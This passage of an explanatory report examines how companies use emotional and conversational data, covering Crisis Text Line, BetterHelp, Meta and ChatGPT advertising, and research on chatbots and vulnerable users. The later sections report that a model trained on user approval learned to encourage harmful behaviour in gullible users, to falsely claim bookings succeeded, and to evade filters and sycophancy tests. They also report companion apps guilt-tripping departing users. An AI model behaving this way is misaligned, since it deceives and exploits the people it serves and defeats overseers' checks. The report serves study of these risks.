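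The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, thought companies would pay to learn from these conversations. The board let her start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai, to train people who were not volunteers, and gave it controlled access to conversations with identifying details removed. Truth or Fiction quotes an old post in which the charity called itself Loris's majority shareholder and mentioned the "potential impact" on its own finances. Loris described its aim as making customer support more human and empathetic.

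Texters had agreed to this in the sense that the charity sent each of them a link to its terms of service. The terms ran to 50 paragraphs, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data with For-Profit*, and the people receiving them were in crisis. The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding board member, wrote in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022) that "A ToS is not consent," though she had voted for the arrangement without believing that anyone would read the terms.

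boyd's reasons for sharing the data never depended on consent. She first supported using old conversations to train the charity's own counsellors, because refusing to learn from them would have left the next texter worse off. She then supported giving access to vetted researchers, and later to Loris, hoping that if more people learned to calm someone in distress, fewer would need a crisis line. Each decision relied on the idea that people can learn from one person's crisis how to help another. That idea is a good one, but it sets no obvious limit on who should be taught, and the board applied it first to volunteers on a suicide line and eventually to customer-service staff. boyd now says she would vote differently.

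The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, argued that commercial use of such messages "crosses an ethical line" however thoroughly the charity anonymizes them. It is hard to say where that line falls, because Loris received lessons about calming people, not a list of people who were upset. Nobody has shown that it used a conversation to influence the person who wrote it. The more likely harm is that people lose trust and stop texting because they expect a company to learn from what they write. A company could also use the lessons either to help angry customers or to put them off, since a calming technique works equally well whether or not the customer deserves a refund.

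Politico exposed the arrangement on 28 January 2022, and the charity ended it three days later, though no regulator had ordered it to. Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices* attributes the decision to a backlash from privacy experts, politicians and the public. The board had already frozen the sharing about 18 months earlier, after employees raised concerns about how the charity was run, but had left the agreement in place.

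Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) that it had asked Loris to delete the data it had shared. It did not mention any models that Loris had already trained on the data, although deleting a conversation does not remove what a model has learned from it. Trujillo (2025), writing for the charity, adds that Crisis Text Line never made money from the sharing.

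The charity had also defended itself by quoting EPIC, which in 2018 had called it "a model steward of personal data". According to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022), EPIC replied that it had based the remark on a discussion of how the charity shared data with academics, and had not done a technical review.

### BetterHelp's questionnaire

BetterHelp sells counselling online. New customers fill in a long questionnaire about their health, in which the company repeatedly promised to keep their answers private, according to EPIC's *FTC Fines Online Therapy Company BetterHelp $7.8 Million for Sharing Health Data* (2023). The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, charged that BetterHelp still passed email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo for advertising.

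Even an email address can be sensitive. A platform can use it to find the person's account, and if the address comes from a therapy company, the platform also learns that this person has probably looked for therapy. Crisis Text Line could remove names because Loris wanted to know how conversations go, but an advertiser needs identities to reach particular people.

The FTC announced its case in March 2023 and made the order final that July. BetterHelp did not admit wrongdoing but had to pay $7.8 million towards partial refunds. The order bans it from sharing health data for advertising and from sharing personal information for retargeting (showing ads to people who have already dealt with a company). BetterHelp must also get express consent before certain other disclosures, limit how long it keeps data, and tell the platforms to delete what it sent them.

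The FTC's order was much firmer than a charity's apology, but it came more than two years after the alleged sharing had stopped. Healthcare Dive reports that the sharing ran from 2013 through 2020. The case was about privacy and broken promises, so the FTC did not have to show that anyone had bought something because they were depressed, and a company that had promised its customers less might have been harder to charge. If the ads were for BetterHelp's own counselling, some people who saw them may have been glad of it.

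### Meta AI and the hiking boots

In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI features to choose the ads and posts they see on its platforms (Meta, 2025). More than a billion people were using Meta AI every month. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Nusca (2025) reports in *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* that users cannot opt out, though they can adjust their ad preferences.

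Meta says it does not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. The list resembles the special categories in European data law, and it covers facts about a person better than it covers passing states. Depression presumably counts as health, but it is less clear whether the list covers a quarrel, a lonely weekend or feeling like a failure. Meta's employees had described that last kind of feeling to a bank in 2017.

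Meta's promise to exclude sensitive topics also mentions only ads, although the company announced that AI conversations would influence both ads and posts. If Anna tells Meta AI that she cannot stop thinking about her sister, the promise does not prevent Instagram from filling her feed with videos about family estrangement. The videos might comfort her or keep her ruminating until two in the morning.

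Meta can collect information about Anna even if she doesn't use the chatbot. Facebook's revised privacy policy covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user, according to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Anna's sister could ask the chatbot how to make up with her, which would tell Meta about a quarrel that Anna has told nobody about.

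No court or regulator in the United States has stopped Meta from using people's conversations with its AI to target ads. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that Meta left out the UK, the EU and South Korea when it began, and that it has not explained how it will filter sensitive topics. Some of the women in the study worried that AI companies would use their questions about sexual and reproductive health to target ads. Meta's list of sensitive topics should prevent this if its software recognises such questions.

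### How ChatGPT chooses an advertisement

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. By the end of August they were running in over 40 countries and bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)).

Suppose Anna, who is on ChatGPT's free plan, asks for a recipe for a party. OpenAI's software checks that her account does not seem to belong to someone under 18 and that the conversation is suitable for advertising. It then compares the conversation with the available ads and with advertisers' hints about which topics they want to appear beside. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a custom language model interprets what she wants from several messages and runs an auction. The winning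 ad, perhaps for a meal kit, appears with a label below the answer.

If Anna has ad personalisation switched on, the software can also use her past chats, her saved memories and her reactions to earlier ads. With personalisation off, it uses only the current conversation and basic facts such as her general location and language. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, explains how to change these settings, view the topics that influence the ads and delete the data. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but not the chats.

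In its guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". It does not give the formula, but auctions of this type usually work like this:

score = bid per click × relevance

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's relevance

Relevance is often an estimate of how likely the person is to click. In the invented example below, a cookbook publisher bids $4 and a shop selling expensive beauty boxes bids $3. Both bids are within or close to the range OpenAI suggests. Anna is usually as likely to click on one ad as the other, but when she feels low, she is more tempted by the beauty box.

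| | Publisher's score | Shop's score | Winner | Price per click | OpenAI's expected income per ad shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening | $4 × 2% = 8¢ | $3 × 2% = 6¢ | Publisher | $3.00 | 6¢ |
| Low evening | $4 × 2% = 8¢ | $3 × 5% = 15¢ | Shop | $1.60 | 8¢ |

On the evening when the user feels low, the shop wins without raising its bid. It pays little more than half as much per click as the publisher paid on the ordinary evening, but OpenAI earns a third more. As with the bandit algorithm in the first section, this happens without anyone having to ask for unhappy customers.

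There is no evidence that OpenAI's estimates of relevance change with a user's mood. The company says that the auction aims to benefit users as well as advertisers, which could mean that the real formula ranks ads lower if people regret clicking them. But most campaigns are now charged by the click or aim for a result such as a purchase, and advertisers can report sales back to OpenAI. The software could therefore learn from this feedback whether users in certain moods are more likely to click or buy.

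### To avoid distress, first detect it

OpenAI's main protection against this is a ban on ads in what it calls sensitive user contexts. The contexts listed in the 20 November 2026 version of its *Ad policies* include significant mental distress, sensitive health conditions, grief, loneliness, relationship distress, serious financial hardship and unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. At the launch in February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) named only health, mental health and politics as examples of "sensitive or regulated topics".

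The longer list addresses some early criticism. In January, the University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) warned that someone who asked how to wind down after a stressful day might see an ad for alcohol delivery, and that "sensitive" had no clear meaning. OpenAI has since described the term in some detail, and it bans ads for alcohol and gambling everywhere in ChatGPT.

But a ban on advertising to lonely people requires finding out who is lonely. OpenAI cannot withhold an ad from Anna on the night of the quarrel unless its software first classifies her conversation as involving relationship distress. To protect her better, it has to know more about her state, and it has to examine the conversations of everyone who might see an ad, most of whom are asking about everyday things such as recipes. This is marketing suppression, as in gambling, but with far more conditions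 to detect. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, asked how a language model could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions.

As with Sky Betting's triggers, much depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold. In this example, 3% of a million conversations are sensitive and each ad brings in 6¢. These figures and the two threshold settings are invented.

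| Setting | Sensitive conversations that get an ad | Ordinary conversations that lose one | Ads shown | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 95%, wrongly blocks 10% | 1,500 | 97,000 | 874,500 | $52,470 |
| Lenient: catches 70%, wrongly blocks 1% | 9,000 | 9,700 | 969,300 | $58,158 |

The lenient setting earns $5,688 more than the strict one and puts ads into 7,500 more sensitive conversations, a gain of about 76¢ for each of those conversations. Nearly all the extra money comes from ordinary conversations where the strict setting blocked ads by mistake, so an engineer could propose the change in good faith as a way to reduce errors. Both settings would comply with the same published policy.

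OpenAI could avoid part of the problem by showing ads only in conversations that are plainly about buying something, such as a comparison of two tents. Its software would then have to recognise shopping, which is easier and less intimate than recognising distress. OpenAI would lose income from conversations that show neither distress nor a plain interest in buying, and some distressed people would still see ads while shopping.

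OpenAI needs to keep a decision to withhold an ad only for as long as the ad would have been on the screen. If it stored these decisions for longer, it would gradually build up a record of when each user had been grieving, lonely or short of money. The ad policies do not specify how long such decisions last or who else in the company can use them. By comparison, OpenAI has promised to limit how long it keeps the safety summaries and how it uses them.

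### An ad on the following day

The ban applies to each conversation separately. If Anna writes on Monday that she hates her face, that conversation should have no ads. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and asks neutrally how two cosmetic treatments differ. The software may reasonably classify this conversation as suitable for advertising, and if personalisation is switched on, it can use past chats to choose the ad.

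Neither the ad policies nor the help page makes clear whether OpenAI can use a conversation that is too sensitive to show ads in to choose ads for later ones. OpenAI may well filter such conversations out. It promises that advertisers never receive sensitive information, but that promise covers only what OpenAI shares. An advertiser who knows nothing about Anna can still benefit if OpenAI's software shows her the ad on a day when she is likely to respond to it.

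Meta and OpenAI each promise a protection that the other does not clearly offer, and a user would need both. Meta promises not to use conversations about health to show ads, which should cover later ads as well as immediate ones, but it does not promise to withhold ads from someone while they are in distress. OpenAI promises to keep ads out of distressing conversations but is less clear about how it may use those conversations for ads later.

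In some cases the ban may not apply even on the same day. OpenAI says that a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily make a conversation unsuitable. Someone might write, "I haven't slept properly since he moved out. Which mattress is best for a small room?" The message mentions insomnia and a break-up, but the question is about a mattress, and household goods are among the main kinds of product that OpenAI allows. The software might or might not apply the ban.

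If a newly single person asks a chatbot about mattresses, showing them a mattress ad would not be manipulation. They asked about mattresses, a good one might help, and a shop assistant would have shown them one too. It would be manipulation if the software chose the most expensive brand because it had learned that newly single people accept higher prices at night. An observer would see the same labelled ad below the same answer in both cases.

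Some people reveal their state without mentioning it. OpenAI predicts whether users are under 18 partly from the times of day when they usually write and how their use changes over time. It uses the prediction to withhold ads from children, which is a good purpose. Similar patterns might reveal insomnia, and a rule that covers only the content of conversations would not stop a company from using them.

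Anna can turn off the use of past chats and memory, and she can use temporary chats, which carry no ads. Personalised ads were not available at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so users there did not face the problem of Tuesday's ad in this form. Elsewhere, the settings mostly help people who suspect they need them.

### The return of health and finance advertisers

In February OpenAI excluded advertisers in dating, health, financial services and politics, though only "at this time", TechInformed reported. According to OpenAI's help page, some health and finance companies may now advertise if they meet strict criteria. In April OpenAI also stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where people ask for medical, legal or financial advice, which it called a "more precise approach". Search Engine Journal points out that the launch announcement no longer describes the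 rules correctly.

| | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Health and finance companies as advertisers | Excluded | Allowed in the US in listed categories, if OpenAI approves them |
| Ads beside a general medical or financial question | Blocked | Not blocked by default |
| Ads beside a personal health condition or mental distress | Blocked | Blocked |
| Ads beside grief, loneliness or relationship distress | Not mentioned | Blocked |

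The rules have therefore become looser in some places and tighter in others. Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* compared archived versions of the policy and found that OpenAI had added personal health conversations, which an earlier version left out, to the sensitive contexts. The overall direction has a sensible idea behind it, since a person who asks how dental insurance works is not necessarily vulnerable and may want to see an offer.

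But the new rules rely much more on the detector. A ban on all health advertising is easy to enforce because a reviewer can check what a company sells. The new rules require software to distinguish someone who is curious about loans from someone who is desperate for one. The approved categories include personal loans, credit cards, dietary supplements and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures, and the customer's state matters a great deal for all of them. OpenAI does ban debt settlement services and any health product that preys "on body image, distress, or vulnerable conditions". But an ordinary, honest ad for a cosmetic clinic would still be allowed, and it could reach Anna on Tuesday.

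### A policy, a barrier and an audit

OpenAI revised its ad policies seven times between March and November 2026. It published a changelog, which is more than many companies do, but a rule that a company can rewrite every few weeks protects users only as long as the company wants it to. A technical barrier is stronger. If the ad software had no connection to past chats, someone would have to build one before using those chats to choose an ad, which would take time and leave traces. An outside audit checks whether the policy or the barrier works as the company describes.

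OpenAI's promises about ads vary in how far technical barriers enforce them. The company says that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that ChatGPT cannot see an ad unless the user shares it. If built that way, this separation would be a real barrier. The ban on ads near expressions of distress relies partly on a classifier, which will sometimes fail. OpenAI's staff and software review the ads and their placement, and the policies name no outside auditor. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights has called for regular independent audits, partly because users cannot tell whether someone has adjusted an answer to favour a product.

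Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes one outside test of ChatGPT's ads. Emma Lurie and three colleagues published the study in August 2026, after running 91 simulated accounts and collecting 3,602 ads. The ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised, but accounts representing people with lower incomes were more likely to receive them. The odds of receiving ads fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of household income, or about 45% for a difference of $30,000. The researchers could not explain the pattern and did not conclude that OpenAI was targeting poorer people. Communicate Online reports no test of whether ads appeared in conversations about distress.

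OpenAI's principles are better than those of most advertising businesses. The company says it does not optimise for time spent, whereas Instagram's overall goal in 2016 was "teen time spent". OpenAI labels its ads, and the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places its approach at the "obvious" end of a range that runs to hidden persuasion. Users who cannot pay can still refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and features. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its main promise, since few brands want their ads beside a conversation about grief. That reason is weaker the next day if the user is talking about something cheerful, because ads would no longer appear beside the conversation about grief.

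OpenAI has reported that its measures of users' trust did not fall as the ads spread. This is good evidence that people do not find the ads annoying or deceptive, but it does little to show whether users are being exploited, which they may not notice.

Researchers could test this with simulated accounts like Lurie's. They would create pairs of accounts with identical histories, have one in each pair write about a break-up on Monday, and have both ask the same question about holidays on Tuesday. With enough pairs, any consistent difference in the number, price or type of ads would mean that Monday's conversation had influenced Tuesday's ads.

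## Experiments on chatbots that act on a user's vulnerability

A test with paired accounts could show whether a user's distress one day affects the advertisements they see the next, but not whether distress makes people easier to influence or what a chatbot would do with a user it had recognised as vulnerable. Researchers have studied those last two questions in experiments with real people and with simulated users. In one simulation, a chatbot came to single out gullible users and encourage them to harm themselves. In a field experiment with thousands of people, eight weeks of covert argument barely changed their opinions.

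### A hidden adviser for a cruel character

*EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes two linked systems. EmoEval measures whether conversations with a chatbot leave a vulnerable person in a worse state, and EmoGuard is designed to prevent this.

To avoid putting real patients at risk, the experiment used nine patients simulated by GPT-4o, three for each of three conditions (depression, delusion and psychosis). Their profiles were based on a collection compiled by clinical psychologists. The simulated patients talked to four popular characters on Character.AI, a site where people chat with fictional personalities. These included the Joker, a demon, and Alex Volkov, a domineering chief executive with manipulative tendencies. Each character had eight ten-round conversations with each patient in each of two chat styles, called Meow and Roar. The patient filled in a standard clinical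 questionnaire before and after every conversation, and the conversation counted as a deterioration if the score worsened by even one point.

| Condition | Deteriorations, Meow style | Deteriorations, Roar style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34.4% | 44.8% |
| Delusion | 91.7% | 94.8% |
| Psychosis | 47.9% | 39.6% |

Qiu and colleagues summarise these results as deterioration in more than 34.4% of simulations, which is the lowest figure in the table. The highest figures, such as delusions worsening in 19 conversations out of 20, are hard to believe and may be due to the simulated patients rather than the characters. GPT-4o played the patients and answered the final questionnaire with access to the conversation, so it may simply have given a deluded patient a higher score after playing that role through ten rounds with a demon character. Another program, the dialog manager, was designed to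 steer conversations towards ethically sensitive subjects. The experiment also had no comparison group of simulated patients who chatted with an ordinary assistant, so it can't show how much of the deterioration the characters caused.

The results are milder under a stricter measure. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and clinical research treats a rise of five points as meaningful. Alex Volkov in the Roar style produced such a rise in 7 of 24 conversations (29.2%). The rates for the other combinations the paper lists ranged from 0% to 8.3%.

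EmoGuard sits between the user and the character. After every three turns, the Emotion Watcher looks for distress, the Thought Refiner looks for biases and flawed assumptions in the user's thinking, and the Dialog Guide suggests how the character could respond helpfully. A Manager condenses their output into brief advice for the character, which keeps its own voice. In one example, the character Alex Volkov keeps his manner but drops some harsh and dismissive language. EmoGuard can also learn from failures. When a patient's depression score rises by three points or more, a model playing a psychologist identifies what in the conversation caused the increase, and the system adds the lesson to its instructions.

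Qiu and colleagues tested EmoGuard on two combinations that had looked risky. The share of conversations with a rise of five points or more fell from 9.4% to zero for Alex Volkov in the Roar style, and from 4.2% to zero for the demon in the Meow style. Smaller rises also became less common. But the same two combinations had scored 29.2% and 8.3% in the first experiment, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on which baseline is used. The numbers are also small. If each setting again had 24 conversations, 4.2% was a single conversation, and the true rate could be as high as 12% even with a result of zero. EmoGuard probably makes these characters less harmful to simulated patients, but how much it would help a person is unknown.

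If Anna spent an evening talking to Alex Volkov with EmoGuard running, he would be slightly kinder to her. The design doesn't require anyone to tell her that a second system is searching her messages for faulty thinking and advising him on how to handle her. If the operator didn't tell her, the system would be influencing her covertly, though with the aim of protecting her. ChatGPT's rerouting had the same structure, but EmoGuard's advice is far more personal.

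As with the health programs in the first section, an operator could change EmoGuard's objective. If it studied conversations that users had ended early, instead of conversations after which patients felt worse, it would produce advice on how to keep people talking.

### Training on approval

EmoGuard's designers decided what it should look for, but *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that a chatbot can start picking out vulnerable users without being designed to.

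The researchers tested what would happen if a company trained a chatbot on its users' approval. Companies have good reasons to try this, since a thumbs-up costs nothing to collect and reflects what customers like. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. It talked to a large number of simulated users, and another model assigned a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to its replies. The researchers then used a training method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make the chatbot more likely to produce replies like the approved ones and less likely to produce replies like the others. They repeated this cycle with more users until approval stopped rising.

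The experiments used four situations. In one, a person tells a therapy chatbot that they are tempted by something harmful, such as drugs, theft or violence. In another, a travel assistant tries to book a ticket and fails, but the traveller cannot see this. The other two involved advice on a risky decision and questions about politics. At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy users liked encouragement, for instance, and the travellers disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to encourage drug use and to claim that it had booked tickets when it had not. This took only a few rounds, which is striking given the model's safety training, though it is roughly what one would expect from rewarding bad behaviour.

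The researchers then made the therapy users more realistic. In the most extreme version, 98% of them rewarded sensible advice and 2% rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour. Their backgrounds described the 2% as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as making their own decisions. After training, the model gave sensible advice to the great majority and encouraged harmful behaviour in the few who would reward it. The result held even when the backgrounds did not describe those few as gullible, so the model could pick them out from other clues.

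Some simple arithmetic shows why such a small group is worth targeting. Suppose that 1,000 users include 20 who approve only of encouragement and 980 who approve only of sensible advice. Then:

sensible advice for everyone = 980 approvals

encouragement for everyone = 20 approvals

encouragement for the 20, sensible advice for the rest = 1,000 approvals

Once a model gives everyone sensible advice, it can gain more approval only from those 20 users, so further training pushes it towards finding them. It doesn't have to identify them perfectly. If it encourages 16 of the 20 and mistakenly encourages 5 of the others, it gets 16 + 975 = 991 approvals, 11 more than before. Each mistake loses an approval, so the model gains only if its correct guesses outnumber its mistakes.

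Training on approval therefore favours a detector that is right most of the time, whereas sales in the first section's invented shop did not. With such a detector, the people who would object to the bad behaviour hardly ever see it. The shop's algorithm also needed somebody to supply a mood estimate, but Williams and colleagues' model learned to detect users' states itself, or something close to it, as a by-product of training.

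This makes the problem hard to find with ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues gave their models standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained with users who all rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users rewarded it, the model scored the same as the original.

### Why the remedies fell short

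As one of two remedies, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting. They did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a company that relied on those tests might have believed it had solved the problem.

The other remedy was to filter the conversations before training. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed those it rated harmful, even if the user had liked them. This often helped. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began trying to talk travellers out of booking at all. In the paper's example, the chatbot asks whether the user really wants to go to New York in such weather.

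The filter did not change what the training rewarded. Travellers are annoyed when they hear about a booking error, but those who decide to stay at home never find out about it. Lying about the booking was the obvious way to avoid annoying them, and the filter could detect that. A remark about the weather that discourages someone from travelling looks harmless to anyone reading the conversation, so it passed the filter and users approved of it. Any filter that catches only the obvious tricks will have the same effect as long as users still reward the others. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the bad conversations, but the model learned to give harmful replies from the borderline ones that remained.

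The researchers also had a model write out its reasoning before it answered, after training in which 10% of users rewarded encouragement. The model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often wrote that it should deceive users for their own benefit. Williams and colleagues warn that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Even so, an auditor could not take expressions of concern for users' wellbeing in a chatbot's logs as evidence that the chatbot was protecting them.

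The users were simulated, so their approval was only as realistic as the models that produced it. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these too are small by the standards of 2026. Training over longer conversations, which might be expected to produce subtler manipulation, was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The study is best treated as an early result showing that the incentive exists and that a model can respond to it.

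### What real users approve of

In April 2025, OpenAI accidentally provided a much larger demonstration when an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but that together they might have caused the sycophancy. The company also said the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. OpenAI withdrew the update. The episode suggests that real users' approval can help push a widely used model towards flattery. But OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one that targeted a vulnerable minority.

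*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about that minority. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. The team used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort users' beliefs, replace their values or take over their personal decisions. In some, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages in full, with instructions on when to send them. Some users later regretted sending messages that did not sound like them.

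A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In about one conversation in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, and the risk of distortion was generally higher when users were more vulnerable. This may be partly because people in trouble ask for different things, so the pattern does not prove that Claude treated them worse.

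The ratings are directly relevant to Williams and colleagues' experiment. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A company that trained on these ratings without correcting for this would reward some of the conversations it should worry about most. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, and even that model sometimes preferred the riskier reply.

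These findings make the simulated 2% more plausible. They do not show that any company's chatbot has learned to seek out such users. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may want a chatbot to make decisions for them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses real people instead of simulated users, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure separately how often a model uses manipulative methods and whether those methods change people's beliefs and decisions. Williams and colleagues could measure only the first with any confidence, because their users were simulated and could not actually be persuaded to take drugs.

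### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and most earn more if people keep talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three collections of chatbot conversations, people said goodbye in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

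The researchers then tested six popular apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of a chat, which ended after four exchanges with a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers ran 200 of these chats with each app and classified the replies to the farewell. Five of the apps responded with an emotional appeal in 37.4% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, never did, and including it would lower the average to 31.2%. In the most common appeal, the chatbot suggested that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it implied that it would suffer, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back.

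The paper calls these "real farewells", although the researchers sent them and only the apps' replies were real. The replies came so early that they cannot have depended on knowing much about the person, and a goodbye doesn't reveal whether someone is lonely, tired or content. The apps were therefore responding to an intention to leave, which is much easier to recognise than states like these, and were not using state detection in the usual sense.

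To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. Jessie replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five appeals copied from the apps. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar farewell and reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows results from both experiments.

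| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

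All five appeals kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as a 14-fold increase in engagement. That is fair for the number of messages, but it sounds bigger than it is because the baseline was close to zero. The most effective appeal kept people for 82 more seconds.

Curiosity explained much of the success of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after every appeal. People's ratings of guilt and enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three-quarters of them, people repeated that they were leaving, and in over 40% they replied politely.

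The most worrying result, in the last column of the table, is that people recognised the "one more thing" hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but were no keener to quit because of it. Pleading and grabbing made them much keener to quit. A company that tuned its chatbot's replies to increase the time people spent chatting, and also tracked how many customers left, would soon drop the pleading and keep the hint. Its chatbot would then seem less manipulative while holding people for longer. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it does not depend on a close relationship.

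These participants were being paid, had only just met Jessie and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year might react very differently to "I need you". De Freitas and colleagues did not test this, and they leave open why the apps reply as they do. A developer may have instructed the model to keep people talking, or the model may have learned to do so in training, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

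### Eight weeks of covert argument

Many people fear that a chatbot could change their beliefs over weeks without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

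The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is strong evidence against the idea that hiding an argument gives it special power. The study lasted two months, and the open conversation shows that people's views on the policy could change. Facebook's news feed experiment, also covert, found similarly tiny effects. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because those experiments put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot cannot force on them in ordinary life. A week earlier, Tadepalli (2026) had argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the impressive results from such studies had not shown up in the real world, and the new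 experiment supports his argument.

The 21 points do not measure manipulation either. Simon (2026) notes in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that people often confuse persuasion with manipulation. In an open conversation, people at least know that they should weigh the reasons they are given.

The covert effect could be small because covert arguments are weak, or because people met very few of them, since most people do not discuss economic policy with a chatbot every day. Suppose that only one person in ten raised the subject, and that the average covers everyone in the group. The effect on that tenth would then be about 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as large as that of the open conversation. If so, a covert chatbot might be much more effective on subjects that people bring up constantly, such as their work, health or relationships. *Brief chatbot interactions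 produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot built to change people's moral judgements had an effect that lasted at least two weeks, so a few exchanges can be enough to influence someone.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. If the three groups were equal in size, about 1,050 people used the covert chatbot. If 2% of them, or 21 people, had moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else had moved, the average shift would have been 0.02 standard deviations, less than the researchers found. An experiment designed to measure the effect on the public would not detect a minority like the one Williams and colleagues' model targeted.

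Most importantly for wellbeing monitoring, the covert chatbot made its case whenever the policy came up, regardless of the person's mood. Changing a political opinion also differs from making a sale, which needs to succeed only once. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. That experiment was not about exploiting low mood, but it shows that talking to a chatbot can affect what people do with their money. The eight-week experiment is therefore reassuring about slow, hidden campaigns on political questions, but it provides little evidence about an offer timed to reach Anna after a quarrel.

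### Arguments adjusted to heart rate and pupils

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing influence that adapts to a person's state. The researchers recruited 24 people to wear a virtual-reality headset and hold four short conversations with a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot argued against opinions they had chosen from a list, on subjects such as education and the cost of living. In two of the conversations, it secretly or openly received data from the headset on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size were varying. It was also instructed to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and never mention the signals. The researchers revealed the sensing only after the second conversation.

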